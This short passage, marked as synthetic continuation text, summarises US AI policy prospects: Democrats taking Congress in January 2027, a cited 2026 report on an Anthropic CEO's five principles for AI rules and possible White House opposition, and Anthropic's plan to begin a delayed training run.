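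American legislation has largely stalled, but Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and could pass a bill. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House may oppose it. Anthropic plans to start its delayed training run that January.
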